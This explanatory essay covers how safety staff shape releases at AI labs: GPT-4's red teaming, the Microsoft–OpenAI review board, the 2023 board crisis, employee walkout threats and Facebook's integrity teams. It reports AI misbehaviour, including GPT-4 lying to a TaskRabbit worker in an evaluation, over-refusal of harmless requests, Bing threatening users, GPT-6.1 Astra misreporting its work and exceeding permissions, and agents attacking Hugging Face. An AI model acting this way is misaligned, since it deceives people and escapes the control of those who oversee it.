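OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually used more than 50, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the report on hazards it published with the model. The experts came from fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear risk, chemistry and law, and they tried to make early versions misbehave, an exercise known as red teaming. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023). In another test, GPT-4 had access to chemistry databases and a purchasing tool. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, it found similar compounds for sale, and one of them arrived at the tester's home.

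The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money, and found that it could not. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

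These tests were limited because the center could not train the model further for the task and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both the further training and the final version. It ran its own adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release.

The experts' work changed the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company collected extra training data so that GPT-4 would refuse to explain how to make dangerous chemicals. OpenAI also removed some erotic text from the original training data and built software to detect misuse.

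Most of the retraining used RLHF, but human raters had not always had clear instructions about refusals, so early versions answered some dangerous questions and refused some innocent ones. To correct this, OpenAI wrote a set of rules and had a copy of GPT-4 use them to classify each answer as a plain refusal, an evasive refusal, a safe reply or something harmful. During training, GPT-4 received extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

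OpenAI also used GPT-4 to reduce invented facts. The model answered a prompt, listed anything it had made up and rewrote the answer without those claims. It then checked the new version, repeating the process up to five times. The original and corrected answers became another pair for training the reward model.

### What the measurements show

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It followed company policy 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. On a standard set of prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

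These figures compare two different models, so some of the improvement might have come from GPT-4 being more capable rather than from the seven months of work. A better comparison uses TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback, it scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI's work on invented facts raised accuracy from 30% for an earlier version to about 60%.

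GPT-4's confidence in an answer had closely matched its chance of being right, but the retraining made that match much worse. Users could also still get around the refusals with carefully written prompts. Even so, OpenAI's safety staff could point to definite changes in a product that millions of people would use, while Google's reviewers could not do the same for Bard.

### How much of the delay was for safety?

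OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. One reason it gave was fear of a race in which companies lowered their standards. The exam results offer some support for this account. The retrained model did no better on multiple-choice exams than the original, so OpenAI apparently had much of GPT-4's ability in August and chose not to sell it yet.

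But OpenAI also made GPT-4 a better product during those months. People preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. An early version refused to tell someone where to find cheap cigarettes, whereas a later one suggested petrol stations and tobacco shops. OpenAI also invited testers to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products", according to an email shared by the red teamer Nathan Labenz and quoted by Sherwood News.

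Even a company with no safety staff would have spent some time training GPT-4 to follow instructions and avoid embarrassing the company. Safety work probably accounts for a good part of the seven months, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much, and people inside might also struggle to.

OpenAI hired forecasters with strong records to predict how GPT-4's launch would affect the pace of AI development. They expected that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI published the forecast and released GPT-4 anyway. One of the four people it credited for the forecasting project was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who was deeply worried about advanced AI.

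The forecasters predicted that a delay would slow the field, which is different from recommending one, and OpenAI had other things to consider. ChatGPT had already alarmed Google by March 2023, so much of the harm the forecasters were trying to avoid may have been done. Still, OpenAI had asked what a more cautious launch would involve, received a clear answer and decided that the drawbacks were too great.

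In the same passage OpenAI cited its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Dario Amodei had tried to protect that promise during negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker investigation in which Amodei recalls discovering a late provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. By this account, Sam Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and finally made another colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this. If Amodei is right, Microsoft could block at least part of a safety commitment that OpenAI was still citing in 2023.

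### The safety board and the test in India

Microsoft also had a say in releases. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, whose procedures dated from 2021. The companies set capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product. Microsoft said they had used this process for GPT-4. Published accounts of the board's disputes generally don't name its members, so it is hard to tell whether any safety staff had a vote.

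In June 2024 Kokotajlo, who had by then resigned, told the New York Times (republished in the NZ Herald) that the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. His main example was from 2022, when Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. When reports arrived that Bing was behaving strangely, he said, the board did nothing to stop a wider launch.

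Microsoft's account has changed. In February 2023, after users published hostile conversations with the new Bing, the company said it had begun testing a chatbot in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the tests at first. In 2024 Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

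Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, though Microsoft may have confirmed the test earlier. The New Yorker found that OpenAI had advised against the test. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

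Shaw's mention of a predecessor to the joint board is puzzling, because Microsoft had traced the board's procedures to 2021. The companies may have had a working arrangement in 2022 that they only later turned into a formal board. That might explain how Microsoft could skip the check, but it would also mean the check was weaker than Microsoft had suggested.

The Indian users had found a real problem with Bing's chatbot. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* traces their complaints to late November 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot told one user, "You are alone and powerless." When the public version began to threaten people in February, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but the test in India had already given Microsoft a chance to discover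 them. GPT-4 may not have produced the replies in India, since Microsoft had tested other models there too.

OpenAI was more cautious than Microsoft about putting the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. It warned Microsoft of the risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. OpenAI's motives may have been mixed, because Bing would bring the technology to the public before OpenAI did. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI finished its own preparations for GPT-4. Even if OpenAI's safety staff had persuaded everyone at the company to wait, Microsoft could still have gone ahead because it had a copy of the model.

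### Testimony from the Musk trial

Several former insiders testified about the safety board in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director in 2022, testified that Altman had told the directors that the safety board had reviewed three variants of ChatGPT. According to Courthouse News, she said it had reviewed only one. A summary of Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, describes what is probably the same incident, but involving three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. In that version, another director, Helen Toner, found out that the safety board had approved just one.

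Altman also failed to tell the directors about the India test, according to the same summary. Madhyamam reports that McCauley heard about it informally, after a meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. Another account of her testimony, from Sarkari Forms, says Altman claimed that OpenAI's legal department had waived a review of GPT-4 Turbo before a launch in India. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo about a year after the India test, so this account probably combines two incidents.

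Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety and policy at OpenAI, did not think the model in India was very dangerous. The breach still mattered to her because she wanted "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably", according to CryptoRank. Skipping the review of a fairly safe model could make it easier to skip the next one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that, under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she also accepted that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI.

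This evidence came out while Musk's lawyers were using former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), and Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations about India. But the witnesses were under oath, and Microsoft eventually confirmed that the tests used GPT-4, after denying it. TechCrunch lists the India test among the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023, about a year after the test. The directors had the legal power to control OpenAI, but they could not enforce a review when nobody told them that Microsoft had skipped it.

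### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and called it a research preview. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which developers could already use, so the company had some reason to treat the launch as minor. Under the rules Microsoft described, a model's capabilities triggered a review, so a free chat interface for an existing model might not have needed one.

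ChatGPT was so important because it was easy to use. OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 slowly, partly to avoid a race, but during that work it released ChatGPT, which started one. OpenAI appears to concede the point in the GPT-4 system card, writing that recent deployments had shown the limits of quiet announcements when the new capabilities were easy to use.

Toner said in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show, that nobody had told the directors about ChatGPT in advance and that they learned of it on Twitter. Bret Taylor, who then chaired OpenAI's board, said he was disappointed that she was returning to old disputes. He pointed to an outside review, which had concluded that the directors did not dismiss Altman over worries about product safety. That conclusion did not contradict what she had said about ChatGPT. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection. He called ChatGPT a low-key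 preview of technology that had been available for months, and said he had talked to the directors about OpenAI's general release plans.

Both accounts could be accurate, since a director could know the general plan and still be surprised by the launch. The directors probably would not have stopped ChatGPT if Altman had told them, because OpenAI's managers did not expect it to be a sensation. A formal review can fail because someone skips it, as Microsoft reportedly did in India, or because nobody recognises which release will matter. Altman has not regretted releasing ChatGPT, and called it a great public service in *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?*, a 2023 profile in The Atlantic.

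### Promises of computing power and longer reviews

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. For safety staff this looked better than a committee seat, because computing power largely determines which research gets done at an AI lab.

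Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The report relied on about half a dozen unnamed people, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that month that his team had struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other parts of the company, the Sun Journal reported. The promise was hard to enforce because OpenAI had not published a schedule or said how it divided its chips, and it could still have argued that most of the four years remained.

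OpenAI made its reviews more formal at about the same time. In December 2023 it set out a plan under which an advisory group would examine safety reports and executives would decide on releases. The board could reverse those decisions, according to Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*. Five months later, staff had just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch, people familiar with the matter told Fortune (2024). OpenAI maintained that its executives fully supported the team running such tests. The nine days are not directly comparable with the six months spent on GPT-4, because GPT-4o was a smaller step and the six months included retraining as well as testing. Even allowing for that, staff could not rely on getting the long preparation they had in 2022.

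### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had abandoned its plan to release the GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

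The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of an internal safety test stopping a planned OpenAI product. Researchers flagged the problem, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, and the head of the responsible team explained the decision in public. OpenAI cancelled the launch shortly before its annual developer conference, on the day its rival Anthropic released a new model. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users even though, by its own later account, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

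OpenAI was also under severe outside pressure. That summer, hundreds of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* also describes improper attempts to reach United Nations and Australian government systems. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. If OpenAI had released a model it knew exceeded its permissions, and that model had then caused another incident, the test results would have been damaging evidence against the company.

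There was also a commercial reason to wait. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to write code and complete long tasks with little supervision, and a customer can't safely delegate work to a system that lies about what it has done. Jain said the model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on hard tasks, but this persistence would be of doubtful benefit if the model also ignored its instructions.

The most likely explanation is that staff influence and outside pressure worked together. OpenAI might not have known how badly the model behaved without the tests, and its executives might have released it with a warning to users if that summer's incidents hadn't happened. No public account shows who made the final decision, whether anyone argued for release, or whether OpenAI had raised its standard after the Hugging Face attack. The case for staff influence would be much stronger if OpenAI had set the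 same standard before the attack. OpenAI plans to keep training the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, so its safety staff will probably have to judge a later version of the same system.

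## Leaving together and threatening to leave

Executives at OpenAI could overrule or skip a release review, but they could not stop employees from leaving. In November 2023, just after the board dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's employees demanded his return and said they might leave. Within two days they had most of what they wanted. The directors who lost their seats included some of the people at OpenAI most worried about advanced AI.

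### What makes a threat work

A company facing such a demand can compare what it would lose by agreeing with what it would lose by refusing. In the simplest case, the employees should win if:

n × p × c > V

Here n is the number of people making the threat, p is the chance that a refusal would make a given person leave, c is what each departure costs the company, and V is the value of what they want it to give up.

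In an invented example, twelve researchers will certainly leave unless their company cancels a project worth $50 million, and each departure would cost it $1 million. Losing all twelve would cost $12 million, so the company keeps the project. If 4,000 employees instead signed a letter against the project, and each had a 2% chance of leaving if it went ahead, the company should expect to lose about 80 people, at a cost of $80 million, and would do better to cancel. The 4,000 are a bigger threat together, even though almost none of them are as committed as the twelve.

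The company can also weaken a large, half-hearted group with small concessions. If an apology and a new committee cut each signer's chance of leaving from 2% to 1%, the expected loss falls to $40 million and the project survives. But people often leave when their friends do. An average of 80 departures might mean a 90% chance of losing 20 people and a 10% chance of losing 620, and a nervous executive may give way to avoid the larger loss.

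The twelve would have more power if nobody else could do their jobs. Losing the only people who understand a training system could stop the work, which would hurt a lab far more than twelve ordinary vacancies. Turner was relying on this when he put his hopes in Jeff Dean at Google.

Only departures that the company could prevent by agreeing count towards p, because someone who will resign regardless has nothing to bargain with. The company must also consider who would leave if it agreed. The two main developers of Google's chatbot left because Google would not release it, and a lab that agreed to slow down might lose its most ambitious engineers to a rival.

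The hardest condition to meet is that employees must prefer to leave once the company has refused. Carrying out the threat means giving up pay, shares and colleagues when the decision will probably stand anyway. Managers who understand this can wait. They have particular reason to doubt an employee who believes her presence makes the lab safer, since by her own reasoning she should stay. Another job offer, or a public promise she would be embarrassed to break, makes her threat more believable.

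A threat to leave is also hard to use twice. If employees stay after a refusal, managers will take their next warning less seriously, and if they leave, they have no further say. Even when the threat works, the company learns which people it depends on and can offer them retention bonuses or train replacements. Employees therefore have a reason to save the threat for something that matters more, and like Thomson's officials, they may keep saving it.

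### Getting others to move

Three hundred engineers might all be willing to leave together and still stay, because none of them knows that the others are willing. The first to leave risks giving up her job and achieving nothing if nobody follows. A petition helps by showing how many people share a complaint, but it does not show how many would resign, because signing is much less risky than resigning.

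One solution is a pledge that binds people only if enough others join. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on LessWrong, applies the idea to AI labs. A researcher would promise to stop work on more capable models for at least K months if at least N employees at each leading lab made the same promise. She could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. Until the pledge took effect, a website would keep the names secret but show the number of signers at each lab, without identifying the lab, so that people could see when the pledge was close to taking effect and prepare.

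The proposal's author took the idea partly from biologists who had agreed to halt work on "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Unlike AI lab employees, those biologists did not work for a handful of companies competing for the same customers. Any way the author had of checking that a signer worked at a lab risked alerting the lab. Many researchers in the United States are foreign, and those on some work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

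If N is low, the companies can manage without the people who stop work, but if it is high, the pledge may never take effect. Even after the threshold is reached, signatories would still be tempted to let everyone else walk out, although publishing their names would make it embarrassing to back out.

A commenter on the proposal estimated that less cautious labs were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would also need researchers at companies such as xAI. The author agreed that second-tier models were close behind and that researchers might be losing their chance to have a large effect. As AI systems take over more of the research, a company loses less when its researchers stop working. Nobody appears to have launched the pledge.

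### The exit that created Anthropic

At the end of 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving. His sister Daniela, who was vice president of safety and policy, left around the same time, along with Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah, Benjamin Mann and others. Jared Kaplan joined them. They announced Anthropic in May 2021 with $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, who was also an early investor in DeepMind.

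Members of this group had wanted to build very large models at OpenAI and to decide how the company used them. They got to build GPT-3 but not to decide how it was used.

Accounts of why they left differ mainly in emphasis. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or an objection to commercial products, noting that he had helped commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was over how to do such things, and that arguing with somebody else's vision was unproductive when he could leave with people he trusted and pursue his own. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that the founders cited governance concerns. Karen Hao's 2025 book gives more weight to the dispute over releasing GPT-3, while Keach Hagey's reporting gives more to the struggle with Greg Brockman for control.

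These explanations are fairly compatible. A researcher who distrusts the people in charge will care more about who controls a project, and each dispute over control will deepen the distrust. Amodei now runs a company that sells AI, so he has a reason to deny that he objected to selling it.

The group seems to have given up on changing OpenAI and started again elsewhere. The best-known accounts do not describe a joint ultimatum. OpenAI went on selling GPT-3 and loosened its controls within a year.

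OpenAI's remaining safety staff lost their most powerful allies, much as Hirschman would have predicted. Paul Christiano left at about the same time. Alignment research continued, and Jan Leike's team published InstructGPT just over a year later. The loss probably affected release decisions more than research, because Amodei had run the projects that produced the models and Leike had not.

Anthropic also gave safety researchers who had stayed at OpenAI another place to work. When Leike resigned in 2024, he moved there to do what Fortune (2024) called "basically the same job", at a time when experienced researchers were reportedly getting pay packages of up to $10 million. Having this alternative mostly made leaving easier, though it should also have made threats to leave more believable. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024 nearly half of the roughly thirty people who had worked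 on AGI safety at OpenAI had left. He thought they had given up individually, without coordinating, so OpenAI never had to consider losing all of them at once.

The founders' effect on competition is harder to judge. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic released Claude publicly in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4. By 2026 it was one of the leading AI companies. Some of its decisions have differed from OpenAI's, most visibly when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The founders almost certainly have more influence over AI than they would have had as unhappy managers at OpenAI. But they gained it by adding another fast competitor to a field they thought was already moving dangerously quickly, though Google, Meta and others would have competed with OpenAI anyway.

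### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Brockman resigned the same day. On Monday Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

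OpenAI's employees published a letter that day warning that they might join the new group unless the directors resigned and brought both men back. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

The OpenAI staff's threat to leave is the clearest evidence that employees can overrule an AI lab's board. The directors had the undisputed legal right to choose the chief executive, but they could not use it against a staff that was ready to go. OpenAI's main assets were its people and its models. Microsoft already had a licence to the models and supplied the computers, so if the staff had moved there, it could have continued much of the work without OpenAI.

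Microsoft's offer also removed the usual obstacles to leaving together, since employees didn't have to look for jobs or wonder where their colleagues would go. The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, publicly promised to match their pay. DeepMind's founders had a pledge of $1 billion but would have had to build a company and buy their own computers.

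Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, and a mass departure would have made the shares nearly worthless. Bringing Altman back was the best way to rescue the sale, which later went ahead and was probably worth millions of dollars to some long-serving employees.

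Employees had motives besides money. The board explained itself badly, and many employees trusted Altman. They wrote in their letter that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Toner later said that people inside had heard the only choices were Altman's immediate return or the end of the company.

Nobody knows how many of the signers would have left. That December, Business Insider reported that many employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. But even if only three in ten had meant it, OpenAI would have lost more than 200 people in a few days.

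Safety staff helped to defeat the board. Leike publicly called on the directors to resign. Sutskever, himself a board member, signed the letter against the board and said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal. Both men left OpenAI six months later. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the removal of three directors focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal" for him. He said people concerned mainly with such risks became increasingly marginal and Altman and Brockman seemed to be consolidating their power, though he admitted he could not see behind the scenes.

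The directors had objected to Altman's lack of honesty with them. According to the outside review, they were not concerned about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the employees who backed him were not taking a side on safety itself. But the result removed people who could have stopped a release, and it showed later directors what might happen if they dismissed him again.

A campaign by OpenAI's staff to delay a dangerous model would have been very different from their 2023 campaign to bring back Altman. Altman would probably have opposed it, Microsoft would have had little reason to offer jobs to people who wanted slower progress, and success could have lowered the value of the staff's shares. Owning shares in a fast-growing company makes staff more willing to threaten a board that endangers growth than to threaten managers who pursue it.

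### The price of leaving

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, as NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* notes. He believed at the time that he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take such shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

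Until then, the agreements had weakened any threat to resign. They made leaving more expensive, so fewer people would do it, and they greatly reduced the damage to OpenAI's reputation when someone did, because a former employee could not explain her reasons. The secrecy also hurt the people who stayed, because an employee who saw five colleagues leave without explanation could not tell whether they shared her fears or had left for other reasons.

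In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against people who warn about risks, and to let staff take their concerns to boards, regulators and, if necessary, the public. These changes would make it safer to leave, but they would not force a company to do what its employees want.

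Ordinary pay also discourages employees from leaving. Companies usually hand over shares gradually, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, left two months before his shares were due, according to NDTV. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public within a year, so many of his colleagues had an unusually strong financial reason to stay. After a public sale, some of them could be rich enough to resign whenever they liked.

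### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers at launch. A copy of that day's list, saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days later.

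The statement followed the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

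The signers did not ask any company to slow down, or ask the government to make one do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The statement contains no pledge to resign or stop work, and none of the 70 signers who added public comments threatened to leave if the government did nothing. Some of the comments were still very strong. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was helping to make a catastrophe more likely.

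The signers had little to gain by threatening to leave, because their employers largely agreed with them and claimed they could not act alone. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. By the end of July, Altman had said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

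In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi took the statement's moderate wording to be deliberate. It let people sign whether they feared extinction or only wanted a plan for emergencies. Zvi thought it struck about the best available balance between saying more and attracting more signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the statement badly understated those dangers. He complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean the recent hacking incident, while many signers meant the possible end of humanity.

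Only a small share of employees signed even this mild request. Andrew Trask, whom Zvi quotes, compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that roughly 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. The share was much larger among the best-known researchers. But more than 90% of OpenAI's employees had signed the letter supporting Altman, which threatened their employer with collapse.

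The signers are notable more for their jobs than for their number. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at Anthropic. Others ran training, infrastructure or research teams at OpenAI, Google and Meta. If a few dozen such people stopped work at every leading lab, they could probably slow development for a while. The list also helped them find each other, which was part of the purpose of the proposed conditional pledge. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, hoped that people at every lab would be able to coordinate once they saw that the others also wanted to slow down. Signing showed that they were worried, but it is not yet clear which of them would give anything up.

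### One resignation and its effect on those who stayed

Coxon, one of the signers, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "gambling with our lives". In February Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had also left, warning that "the world is in peril", as CNN (2026) reported. The same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising. Neither of these earlier departures is known to have changed what the companies did.

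Coxon's resignation got a bigger response because people still working at the labs backed him publicly, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind then gave their own warnings. A colleague at Anthropic wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times and based on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies. His exit seems to have made it easier for others to speak out while keeping their jobs.

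Some of them also urged their executives to pause development. Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that he was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow its progress. Employees may have influenced the timing, but both men had said similar things in July. "Pacing the Frontier" had also made it a condition that competitors slow down together, and had left that condition to governments. According to The Irish Times, companies feared that agreeing among themselves to slow down could break competition law, and that Chinese rivals would overtake them.

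Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a new group that week called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers act together to hold a company to its safety commitments. She told employees who were wondering whether to leave that they should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". There is no public sign that the coalition has collected promises to resign or said which broken commitment would lead to a walkout.

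People outside the labs have been more willing than employees to set a date for a walkout. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* calls on the American public to walk out on 20 October 2026. Its partners include the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and a nurses' union, whose members can't stop a training run by walking out.

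## Facebook's integrity teams and the Haugen disclosures

Frances Haugen left Facebook in 2021 with a large collection of internal research, memos and meeting notes, which reached The Wall Street Journal, financial regulators and Congress. Most employees who give up on changing a company leave with little more than their own account. Facebook sold advertising, not AI models, although machine learning decided what its users saw. But it employed hundreds of people to find and reduce the harm its products did, and the documents show what those employees found, what they proposed and how executives replied. No documents as detailed about safety staff have come out of an AI lab.

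Frances Haugen told the Senate that she joined the company in 2019 because someone close to her had become radicalised online and she wanted to help build a less toxic Facebook (*Statement of Frances Haugen*, 2021). She became the lead product manager for civic misinformation, meaning false claims about elections and public affairs.

### The integrity teams and their reviewers

Facebook created its integrity teams in 2017 and spread them around the company. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes engineers and data scientists whose job was to reduce fake news, spam and clickbait. A related group called Common Ground worked on hostility between political opponents. The teams had evidence from 2016, when a Facebook researcher found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups and reported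 that the company's own recommendation tools were responsible for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups.

Staff could test a change on some users and compare them with everyone else. They measured how much harmful content people saw and how engaged they were, including comments, reshares and how many people used Facebook each day. Advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's revenue, so the company needed people to keep coming back. If a change reduced both misinformation and engagement, someone senior had to decide whether to accept the loss of engagement.

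Any significant change an integrity team wanted to make to how posts were ranked also needed approval from engineering managers and the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Employees called this review "Eat Your Veggies". When the departments could not agree, Mark Zuckerberg decided. Below him, Joel Kaplan, who ran public policy and had been a deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, often had the deciding say, according to Seetharaman (2018).

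Kaplan's team worried about accusations of political bias. Integrity staff had found more accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a rule against clickbait headlines reduced conservative content more. Facebook shelved Common Ground in 2018 partly for this reason. Kaplan said he was trying to bring discipline and rigour to the process. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the review, thought some engineers had overreacted to the 2016 election. In *Investments to Fight Polarization*, Rosen (2020) defended the review as an answer to critics who said technology companies did too little to foresee how people might misuse their products.

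These are fair arguments for having a review. A few engineers probably should not decide on their own to change what political news a country sees. But the policy and communications departments could block projects meant to reduce harm, and the integrity teams had no equivalent power over projects that increased it.

An early dispute concerned hyperactive users. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence over what spread than someone who engaged with 15. The heaviest users were unusually partisan, and some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, came to Facebook in January 2017 to lead the news feed's integrity team. His team proposed reducing the heaviest users' influence and called the proposal "Sparing Sharing".

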